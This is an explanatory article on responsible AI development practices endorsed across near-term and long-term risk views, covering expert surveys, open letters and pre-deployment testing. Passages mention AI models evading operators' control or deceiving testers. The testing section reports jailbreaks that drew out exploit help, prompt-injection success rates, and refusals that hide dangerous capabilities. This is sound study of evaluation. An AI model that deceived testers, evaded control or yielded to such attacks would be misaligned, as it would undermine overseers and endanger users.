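# Responsible AI development practices endorsed across views on long-term risk

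## What are the shared practices, and what divides the people who share them?

Responsible AI development loosely refers to the precautions that AI developers take, or that other people ask them to take, when they build and release their systems. The people asking disagree about what the precautions are for. Some worry about present harms from AI systems, such as discrimination, unsafe chatbot advice, surveillance, and wrongful automated decisions. Others worry about long-term risk, the possibility that much more capable AI causes a catastrophe, perhaps because humans lose control of it. They call a risk to humanity's survival or future an existential risk. The two groups have argued in public for about a decade, but they often recommend the same practices to developers.

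Most of the recommendations concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Deployment means putting a model to use. It often starts with internal deployment, when a company's own staff use a model before the public has seen it. Many newer systems are agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

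### The six practices

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before it goes into use. It includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave. It can already catch a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. People who worry about the longer term also want it to show whether a model could evade its operators' control, while the operators can still restrain it.

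Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. A benefits officer who can overturn an automated refusal provides oversight, as long as the officer actually reviews the case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that review a formality. The longer-term purpose of oversight is to ensure that people can still shut down agents far more capable than today's. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report by an international group of researchers and officials, comes with ten principles for managing agents, which list "interruptibility" and "human oversight" separately.

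Sharing safety information means that a developer tells others about incidents, near misses, flaws, test results and safeguards. It does not include sharing how to make models more capable. If one company reports how its chatbot failed a suicidal user, another can fix the same flaw before it hurts anybody. A future report might warn that a model deceived its testers, and every other laboratory would have reason to want that warning quickly.

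Avoiding races is harder to define as a practice, because one company can hardly do it alone. Racing dynamics are competition that rewards developers for cutting precautions to be first. Slowing down now would give developers time to fix products before customers encounter the faults. The long-term fear is that someone will build a system nobody can control because a rival was about to build one.

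In independent evaluation, people the developer does not control assess its AI systems. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. An outside auditor may discover that a hiring tool marks down women when the vendor did not want to check. And if models ever become dangerous to whole societies, the public will want better grounds for trust than the developer's assurances.

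Engaging critics of present harms means listening to the researchers and affected people who document the harm AI already does, and giving them some influence over decisions. They know of failures that a company's own tests miss. A less obvious, longer-term hope is that a company used to correcting itself under criticism will also respond to a warning about something worse.

Advocates argue that each of these practices reduces harm from the systems people use now and would also lower the danger from much more capable systems, if those arrive. A developer therefore has good reason to adopt all six without first deciding how large long-term risk is. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, call this kind of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory for when people agree on what to do while disagreeing about the reasons.

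### What each side fears

The long-term worry goes back to the early days of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. According to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems after early predictions of human-level AI failed, and many came to believe that talk of thinking machines hurt their respectability. Such talk became widespread again with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

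By then machine learning was already used in medicine, advertising and criminal justice. Research on its social effects gained momentum as deployed systems began to cause documented harms, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Two conferences for this research, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, had already raised an objection that people still make. Crawford called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the same fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

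The dispute reached a much larger public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which collected over 30,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) name Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji among the many experts who criticised the two documents.

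Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the two sides of the dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary*, but warn that their descriptions are stereotypes. One side thinks AI causes harm by amplifying old prejudices and unequal power, and that this harm falls hardest on people with the least protection. They fear that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from these problems. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, points to the $336 million that one funder, Open Philanthropy, has directed to AI safety research. The other side fears that nobody has a reliable method for giving a powerful system goals compatible with human ones, and complains that its opponents respond with insults instead of arguments.

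Bristow and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to the factual question of how likely humans are to build agents they cannot control. If the chance is negligible, much of the long-term programme looks like waste. But they also find a difference in values that would remain even if the two camps agreed on the odds. The long-term camp leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who are worst off now. Baum finds it ironic that the principle that all lives count equally underlies the objection to racial bias and also leads some people to put future people first because there will be far more of them.

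### Why the labels fit badly

Journalists and researchers usually call the first camp "AI ethics" and the second "AI safety". Neither name distinguishes its camp from the other. Concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, as Bristow and colleagues point out, and bias is a safety issue for someone the police wrongly single out because of a biased system.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety broadly enough to cover any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but they show that the same researchers often treat those subjects as marginal. Their definition is a proposal about how people should use the term, so it is not evidence that the camps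 already agree.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found a large body of work on the faults of current systems. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a problem far removed from human extinction. The search may have skewed this result, because "robust" was one of its three safety keywords and the review left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Still, many people do safety work without any view on superintelligence.

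Official usage, by contrast, has narrowed. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition drops them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and leaves the broader concerns to other bodies. People who share the label also don't necessarily agree on the six practices. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, sees the safety community splitting into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely".

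### Attempts at reconciliation

Baum called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists" but argued that the division that mattered was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on professional norms, technical research and policy. Baum's example of such research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on unintended harm from AI systems. It discusses near-term accidents, but its lead author, Dario Amodei, thought the problems applied equally to distant systems. Baum also argued that researchers who learn to care about today's social effects will keep the habit as the technology advances, much as norms against slavery have lasted. The slavery comparison is an analogy, and Baum offers no evidence that the habit carries over. The scheme also has no obvious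 place for companies that build AI for profit.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each camp would benefit from reading the other's work. Long-termists should care about the policies, collaborations and research directions chosen now, because these could shape what happens much later. People focused on immediate problems could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning.

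Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the vocabulary. They found four separate questions inside the distinction:

- Capabilities: does the researcher study today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does the work concern immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher look at effects of every size or give priority to the very large?

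Each of these questions is a matter of degree, and the same issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. Injustice from current algorithms, for example, could entrench inequality for generations, which makes it a long-term effect of a near-term capability. Mixing the questions up also leads people to refute claims that nobody made. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that clearer terms would not end the dispute, because people would still disagree about how fast AI will advance and what people today owe to future generations.

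Bristow and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2023, call the two-camp picture a "false binary". They identify many more groups, including open-source developers, security professionals and technological accelerationists. They also say the two supposed camps share worries about competitive pressure and weak accountability, support for many of the same regulations, and a belief that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo. The topic is sensitive enough that they thank nobody by name in their acknowledgements and withheld some of their references.

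All of these writers wanted the quarrel to end, which may have made them generous in finding common ground.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, held from 2020 to 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers. They labeled papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed, and they labeled authors based on their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

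The study's headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about 50%, so the separation is real. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay inside their own group. These figures produce 83.1% only if every link counted is within safety, within ethics, or between the two. (For each link between the groups, there would be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83.1%.) The calculation therefore has no separate category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Either the study left their links out or it assigned these authors to one side. This makes it hard to tell from the 83.1% figure how the people most likely to bridge the two communities collaborate.

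The second result, as stated in Roytburg and Miller's abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of all bridging connections between the safety and ethics communities. This claim is unchanged in the version they published in July 2026. In the detailed results, which count authors instead of papers, 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of the network, in which a few prolific people are connected to many others, rather than from the divide itself.

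Distances in the network are also mixed evidence of a divide. About 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. But the share is only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure they are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Whether two people have written a paper together is very weak evidence of whether they agree. People write with their students, their colleagues and others who use the same methods. Two researchers who have never met may want the same law, and co-authors can disagree completely about extinction. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, which need not mean a lack of intellectual exchange. Their keywords can also place two people who favour the same practice in different camps because they use different words for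 it. For example, "AI auditing for safety" is on the safety list and "algorithmic audit" is on the ethics list.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers for signs of disagreement. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field. The researchers checked a sample of 272 papers and reached substantial agreement with the model only after reviewing its reasons. The study classed 95.4% of papers as "disengagement". Most papers in both fields never mention the other field, and an article on noisy training data, for example, has no particular reason to, so the label does not imply a refusal to engage. Only 32 papers, under 1%, set out to reject the other side's framing. The open hostility of 2023 may be found mainly on social media, which the study did not cover.

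In the 163 papers that did engage, the model recorded 1,254 stances towards particular risks and remedies. About 71% were endorsements, 26% accepted the point with conditions, and 1.4% contested it. These figures probably overstate agreement, because authors tend to write about remedies they like and nobody independently checked this part of the coding. Public oversight, including auditing and incident reporting, came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that did. The papers that discussed racing largely agreed that competition undermines precautions. They differed mainly over whether anyone could make cooperation between developers and states credible enough to enforce.

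## Who endorses the practices, and how strongly?

Joint papers and citations are poor evidence of what people want AI developers to do. Experts stated their views directly in two surveys, in 2023 and 2024. Since then, forecasters with opposite expectations of AI have published a list of what they agree on, and trade unions, religious groups and AI company employees have signed public statements.

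### The 2023 survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports an April and May 2023 survey that asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the labs. They invited 92 people and 51 answered, of whom 25 worked at a lab, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Respondents rated 50 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

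On average, 85% of respondents supported each statement and fewer than 5% opposed it. Ninety-eight percent wanted labs to assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models and bring in outside red teams. No respondent disagreed with pre-deployment risk assessment, which scored 1.9. Some of these practices were still only planned in 2023. OpenAI had said it would commission outside audits in future, but the researchers found no similar announcement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

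The lowest score, 0.4, went to the statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. It was the only one of the 50 without majority support. About 42% agreed, 13% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Support was also weak for the statements that labs should not deploy a model much more capable than any existing one (0.6) and that they should let researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before deployment (0.7).

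These three statements concern sharing and racing, so support for the six practices is uneven. But other statements on the same two subjects scored much higher. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs scored 1.7, and nobody opposed sharing information about security incidents. Pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6. Respondents seem to have wanted labs to warn one another about faults and to stop in an emergency, but they were less sure that a lab should tell its rivals what it is about to release, or hold a model back merely because the lab is ahead.

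Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but participants at a workshop they held during the survey period listed obstacles to good practice that would fit these answers. Cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust problems, and a lab that discloses a risk may be supplying evidence for a later lawsuit against itself.

Lab employees were more enthusiastic than outsiders, with an average score of 1.54 across all statements, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They were also far more supportive of scrutiny by rival labs (1.2, against 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society), but less supportive than academics of notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5). The groups were small, and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, so these scores don't establish that people inside the industry would rather answer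 to their peers than to the state.

The survey barely covers two of the six practices. Its main statement on human oversight, which scored 1.6, calls for an emergency plan to switch systems off or override their outputs. No statement covers officials' routine checks of automated decisions. The survey also has no statement asking labs to engage critics of present harms. The closest one, which asks labs to notify the people a model will harm before deploying it, scored only 0.9, and 22% of respondents said they didn't know. When the researchers asked what was missing from their list, respondents suggested citizens' assemblies and consultation with civil society groups about which risks are acceptable.

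The choice of respondents matters even more. The researchers selected people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, including the philosopher Toby Ord, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. None of the five critics that Sætra and Danaher name is on that list. Some may be among the 18 anonymous respondents, but the survey still mostly covers people who take AGI seriously. It shows strong agreement within that group, including between lab employees and outsiders, but cannot show whether critics agree with them.

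The wording was also vague, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised the scores. A respondent could support "third-party model audits" without deciding who the auditor would be, what the auditor could see, or what should happen after a bad result.

### Do the same measures serve both concerns?

A better test is to ask the same people whether a given precaution works against both kinds of harm. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes close. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed the survey. They judged 27 measures against four risks taken from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of human control over AI is not among the four, so the weapons risk has to stand in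 for the long-term worry. It is an imperfect substitute, because many people who doubt that AI will escape control still worry about terrorists using it.

The researchers also asked each expert to choose the ten measures that would work best together, and charted the choices by field. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give the share of all 76 experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would reduce the risk. The last two give the share of the 29 AI safety experts and of the 14 experts on discrimination and bias who chose it as one of their ten, converted from the chart's percentages of the whole sample.

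| Measure | Effective against weapons risks | Effective against bias | Chosen by AI safety experts | Chosen by bias experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before deployment | 87% | 79% | 76% | 57% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 86% | 78% | 52% | 43% |
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| Outside assessment of testing procedures | 83% | 74% | 41% | 57% |
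| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 82% | 80% | 34% | 64% |
| Whistleblower protections | 75% | 70% | 52% | 57% |
| Transparent governance structures | 67% | 61% | 21% | 57% |
| Risk assessments before development | 66% | 53% | 7% | 50% |
| Red lines that trigger a halt | 78% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| Deployment in stages | 62% | 58% | 59% | 21% |
| Identity checks on customers | 70% | 39% | 38% | 7% |
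| Advanced information security | 66% | 36% | 52% | 14% |
| Restrictions on capabilities | 75% | 33% | 52% | 29% |

At least three quarters of the experts thought that outside audits, pre-deployment assessments and advanced access for outside researchers would reduce both weapons risks and bias. A majority considered 19 of the 27 listed measures effective against both.

Still, 25 of the 27 measures scored higher for weapons. The gap is widest for measures that keep a dangerous ability away from the wrong people, such as capability restrictions, identity checks and information security. A hiring tool that marks down women does so when a known, paying customer uses it, without anyone having to steal it. Someone who cares mainly about discrimination therefore has little reason to spend effort on these precautions, even though they are sensible against someone who wants to poison people.

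Incident reporting came top for weapons, at 91%, but fell to 70% for bias. Several experts compared it with the reporting systems in aviation. A near miss between aircraft is easy to recognise as an incident, but discrimination in hiring may appear only when someone compares thousands of applications. Some experts also thought that auditors might struggle to identify bias and slowly developing risks, and that safety drills suit sudden emergencies better than gradual harm.

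The two groups of experts also chose somewhat differently. Outside audits and incident reports were popular with both, but the AI safety experts often added information security and deployment in stages, which limit how a model spreads. The bias experts preferred measures that let outsiders see what a company is doing. Half of them also wanted a risk assessment before development starts, compared with only two of the 29 safety experts. With just 14 bias experts, one person's choice changes a percentage by about seven points, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general pattern is still plausible, because many critics of present harms ask whether a company should build a system at all, and testing the finished product comes too late to answer that question.

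Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator oversaw them. These assumptions are generous, since an audit is bound to look effective if the auditor is competent, has all the access needed and can count on a regulator to act on the findings. Several participants complained about how much they were asked to assume. The percentages are best read as estimates of what the measures could do under good conditions, and they are weak evidence about how well voluntary versions run by the companies themselves would work. The survey also left out most of the costs, so respondents who agreed that a measure would reduce a risk did not necessarily want it adopted.

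Like the GovAI researchers, Uuk and colleagues chose their experts deliberately instead of drawing a random sample. Three quarters of the people they approached did not complete the survey, and only six of the 76 who did worked in industry. AI safety was the largest field represented. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. None of this makes the answers wrong, but people who consider the whole exercise misguided may be underrepresented because they had little reason to complete a long questionnaire about it.

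None of the 27 measures is mainly about human oversight of everyday decisions, agreements between companies to avoid a race, or engagement with critics. So the best evidence that the same precautions serve both concerns covers only three of the six practices: testing, independent evaluation and sharing safety information.

In a later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts assigned the most responsibility for 24 AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public were the most exposed. For each of five risks, they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10%, even with pragmatic precautions in place. The five included weapons and cyberattacks, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which usually appear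 on the other camp's list. However, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the result is not evidence that these experts expect anything close to extinction.

### Opposite forecasts, similar advice

The surveys average the opinions of people who didn't have to reach agreement with one another. In 2025, a small group with sharply opposed expectations about AI tried to write down what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. Some of them attended a workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find few. The AI researcher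 Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published that November. It lists eleven points of agreement.

Several of these amount to endorsements of the shared practices:

- Developers of frontier AI should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
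- Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, which for these authors include nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions.
- Information about safety incidents and evaluation results should reach the public quickly.

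The authors also agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and they want controls that would work even if the problem stays unsolved. They disagree about how long these controls would last. The "AI 2027" authors expect them to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which is why alignment matters so much to them. They can also imagine handing important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is safe. The agreement on human control is explicitly about "current AIs", and its authors may disagree about later ones.

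They also made shared forecasts, one of which has already failed. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. The forecast could still hold if mathematics doesn't count as science, or if any human help disqualifies a result, but neither is a natural reading.

Another prediction is becoming less plausible. The authors expected that until "strong AGI" arrives (roughly, AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can), AI would mostly be a tool that cannot work alone for long. The computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that agents can now discover and exploit flaws in real software, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers. According to the statement itself, the leading companies think they may be close to automating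 AI research. The prediction that most existing benchmarks would soon become too easy has held up much better.

The policy advice did not depend on the forecast about science. The authors presented their proposals as sensible "in any possible future world", and a sceptic who now expects faster progress has no obvious reason to want fewer audits.

But the essay bridges only a disagreement about what AI will be able to do. The two camps also disagree about whose harm comes first, and the essay hardly mentions discrimination or surveillance. The authors agree that the spread of AI through the economy is "generally good", which many critics of present harms would dispute. The authors are also a handful of people who already knew and respected one another. Their agreement shows that people who disagree about AI's future abilities can support the same audits, but not how many others on either side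 would do so.

### The coalitions of 2026

More people signed statements in 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) was published in March, and its organisers describe it as a declaration for keeping humans in charge of AI. It is backed by a wide range of organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Groups that campaign on existential risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, also back it.

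The groups that want humans in charge presumably do not all have the same reasons. A union wants to protect its members' jobs, while Pause AI fears that humanity will lose control. This is close to what Stix and Maas meant by an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea they borrowed. But few people inside or outside the industry would openly reject "keeping humans in charge", and supporting that principle does not commit a group to any particular view on audits or incident reports.

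Four open letters from the second half of the year are more specific. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared them:

- *Pacing the Frontier* (July), in which 1,386 employees of frontier developers ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.
- *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September), with more than 200 signatures from academics, civil society and people who evaluate AI systems.
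- *Trust Needs Evidence* (October), on principles for independent evaluation, with 141 signatories, including some from companies and governments.
- *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October), signed by 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mainly from the "global majority", roughly the countries outside the West.

Pielemeier finds that all four respond, at least in part, to the speed of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential. Three also call for shared standards. In their letters, the employees and the human rights group both blame this speed on competition between companies and between countries. The employees fear that AI will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, while the human rights group says the pace worsens existing inequalities and leaves regulators further behind.

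Even so, relatively few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier takes this, together with the letters' different priorities and separate organisation, as a sign that the field lacks coordination. Pielemeier has a stake in the matter as executive director of the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human rights letter. The overlap is also low partly because only employees of frontier developers could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so an academic who fully agreed with it could not have signed. As with co-authorship, the lack of overlap is better evidence of separate social circles than of opposed opinions.

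Some individuals do express support across this divide. Laura Weidinger, lead author of a 2021 classification of language model harms that covers discrimination and misinformation, commented in support of *Pacing the Frontier*. Weidinger's objection to a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest would also fit in the human rights letter.

Governments have moved in the same direction on testing. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the organisation Concordia that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, increases scrutiny as a model crosses set thresholds, and the EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. This is support for one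 practice, aimed at the most extreme dangers, and it shows little about whether the same governments want independent critics to examine their own use of AI.

### Who holds back, and why

Hardly anyone argues publicly that developers should skip testing or hide accidents. People object to particular versions of the practices, especially compulsory ones. GCSP also describes a cybersecurity-based framework that rejects mandatory licensing and any duty to obtain clearance before release. A company or government can sincerely favour testing and still oppose giving a regulator the power to block a release.

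Open-weight models are another source of disagreement. On July 24, 2026, according to the newsletter sunshinefm's *suddenly everyones discovered stationery*, a group of technology companies published a letter defending downloadable models. They argued that the United States needs such models to compete, to protect its computer systems and to keep its lead in technology. The letter's supporters included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Their argument is compatible with testing a model before release and letting outsiders examine it. Independent researchers may find an open-weight model easier to study, since they don't need permission. But a developer who has published the weights can no longer check who the users are or widen access in stages. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared four days later, and Meta employees were among its signatories, so a company's position is an unreliable guide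 to its employees' views.

This disagreement had already appeared in the GovAI survey. One of the survey's statements was that labs should not open-source a powerful model unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe. It scored a respectable 1.3, but 14% of respondents disagreed, making it one of the most disputed items on the list. Those who disagreed may have objected to the burden of proof, because there is no agreed way to demonstrate that a powerful model is safe.

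Competition gives companies another reason not to adopt the practices. Participants in the GovAI workshop pointed out that a lab might accept lower profits in exchange for safety only if the other labs did the same. A company that adopts a practice alone could lose a product launch, a risk its employees don't take when they endorse the practice in a survey. Lab employees could therefore give the practices high scores while the labs change very little.

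Others hesitate to endorse the practices because they consider them too weak. Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues warned that audits alone may be insufficient for complex, long-term or systemic risks, and 46% of respondents included a ban on high-stakes applications among their ten measures. A majority of both the bias experts (nine of 14) and the safety experts (15 of 29) chose the ban, so they wanted some uses of AI to be off limits however well the developer had tested the model.

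## What can testing before release show?

Testing before release is among the least disputed of the six practices, but neither survey included a question about what a good test result would prove. A developer can't test every conversation a model will have, so it tests a sample and infers how the model will behave in the rest. That inference is much more reliable for some harms than for others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good running example. In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI published this one on September 3, the day it released Astra, and has revised it several times since.

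### The steps of an evaluation

The developer first chooses which harms to test for. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company also tests for more everyday harms. It checks how Astra responds to people at risk of self-harm, how good its medical answers are, and whether it follows stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders when the user is under 18.

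The main body of the card has no section on bias, but there is one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Its tests include the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model uses stereotypes to fill gaps in short scenes about people from different social groups. An employer couldn't tell from a good score whether a hiring tool built on the model marks down women, because that also depends on the instructions, data and cut-offs that the tool's maker adds later.

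Someone then has to turn each harm into scored tasks. For mental health, OpenAI uses simulated users to hold long, difficult conversations with the model and measures the share of replies that comply with its safety policies. It builds many of its user-safety tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so failure rates on these tests are much higher than in ordinary use.

Letting a novice try to make a biological weapon with a model's help would be unsafe, so OpenAI uses substitute tests, including 322 questions by virologists about laboratory work. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI reasons that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things a would-be attacker lacks. If that is mistaken, the scores are weaker evidence of how much a model would help an attacker.

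A test of dangerous abilities should also find the most a model can do, which is difficult when the model has learned to refuse. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them fully. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. For some other tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals. OpenAI still treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more tools or longer runs might reveal greater abilities.

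Red-teamers test a model by acting as attackers. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. Through these searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and then added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

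Results like these depend heavily on who attacks and how many attempts they get. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan used different attacks, allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5%. Both figures describe the same kind of weakness, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's would probably feel much safer than one who saw only Gray Swan's.

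Next, the developer compares the results with a standard. The table shows some of Astra's dangerous-capability and user-safety tests. Refusals count as correct answers in the four laboratory percentages.

| What the test measures | Astra's result | What OpenAI compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 63% | Threshold of 31% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 45% | Threshold of 54% |
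| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats | 90% | Threshold of 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 63% | Threshold of 36% |
| Predicting which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | Threshold of 0.75 |
| Quality and safety of answers for clinicians | 64.7 | Previous model's 60.5 |
| Making unauthorised transactions during office tasks (lower is better) | 4.3% | Previous model's 7.4% |
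| Leaking data during office tasks (lower is better) | 4.5% | Previous model's 8.8% |

Astra passed three of the four laboratory thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as having "High" biological capability, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. The coronavirus test is one of four for the "Critical" level, which concerns new threats, and Astra reached none of those thresholds. A threshold is most useful when the developer sets it before seeing the results, because it is tempting to move one that a finished product has crossed. OpenAI admits that choosing thresholds was difficult for the newer biology tests, where it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

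The table compares the user-safety results only with the previous model's score, not with a threshold. Improving on the previous model is a weaker standard than being safe enough, and developers do not always meet even that. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did, but released it anyway, noting that the safety instructions in its own chat product improved the responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor but worse in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. People who care mainly about present harms could fairly ask why these results don't have thresholds too.

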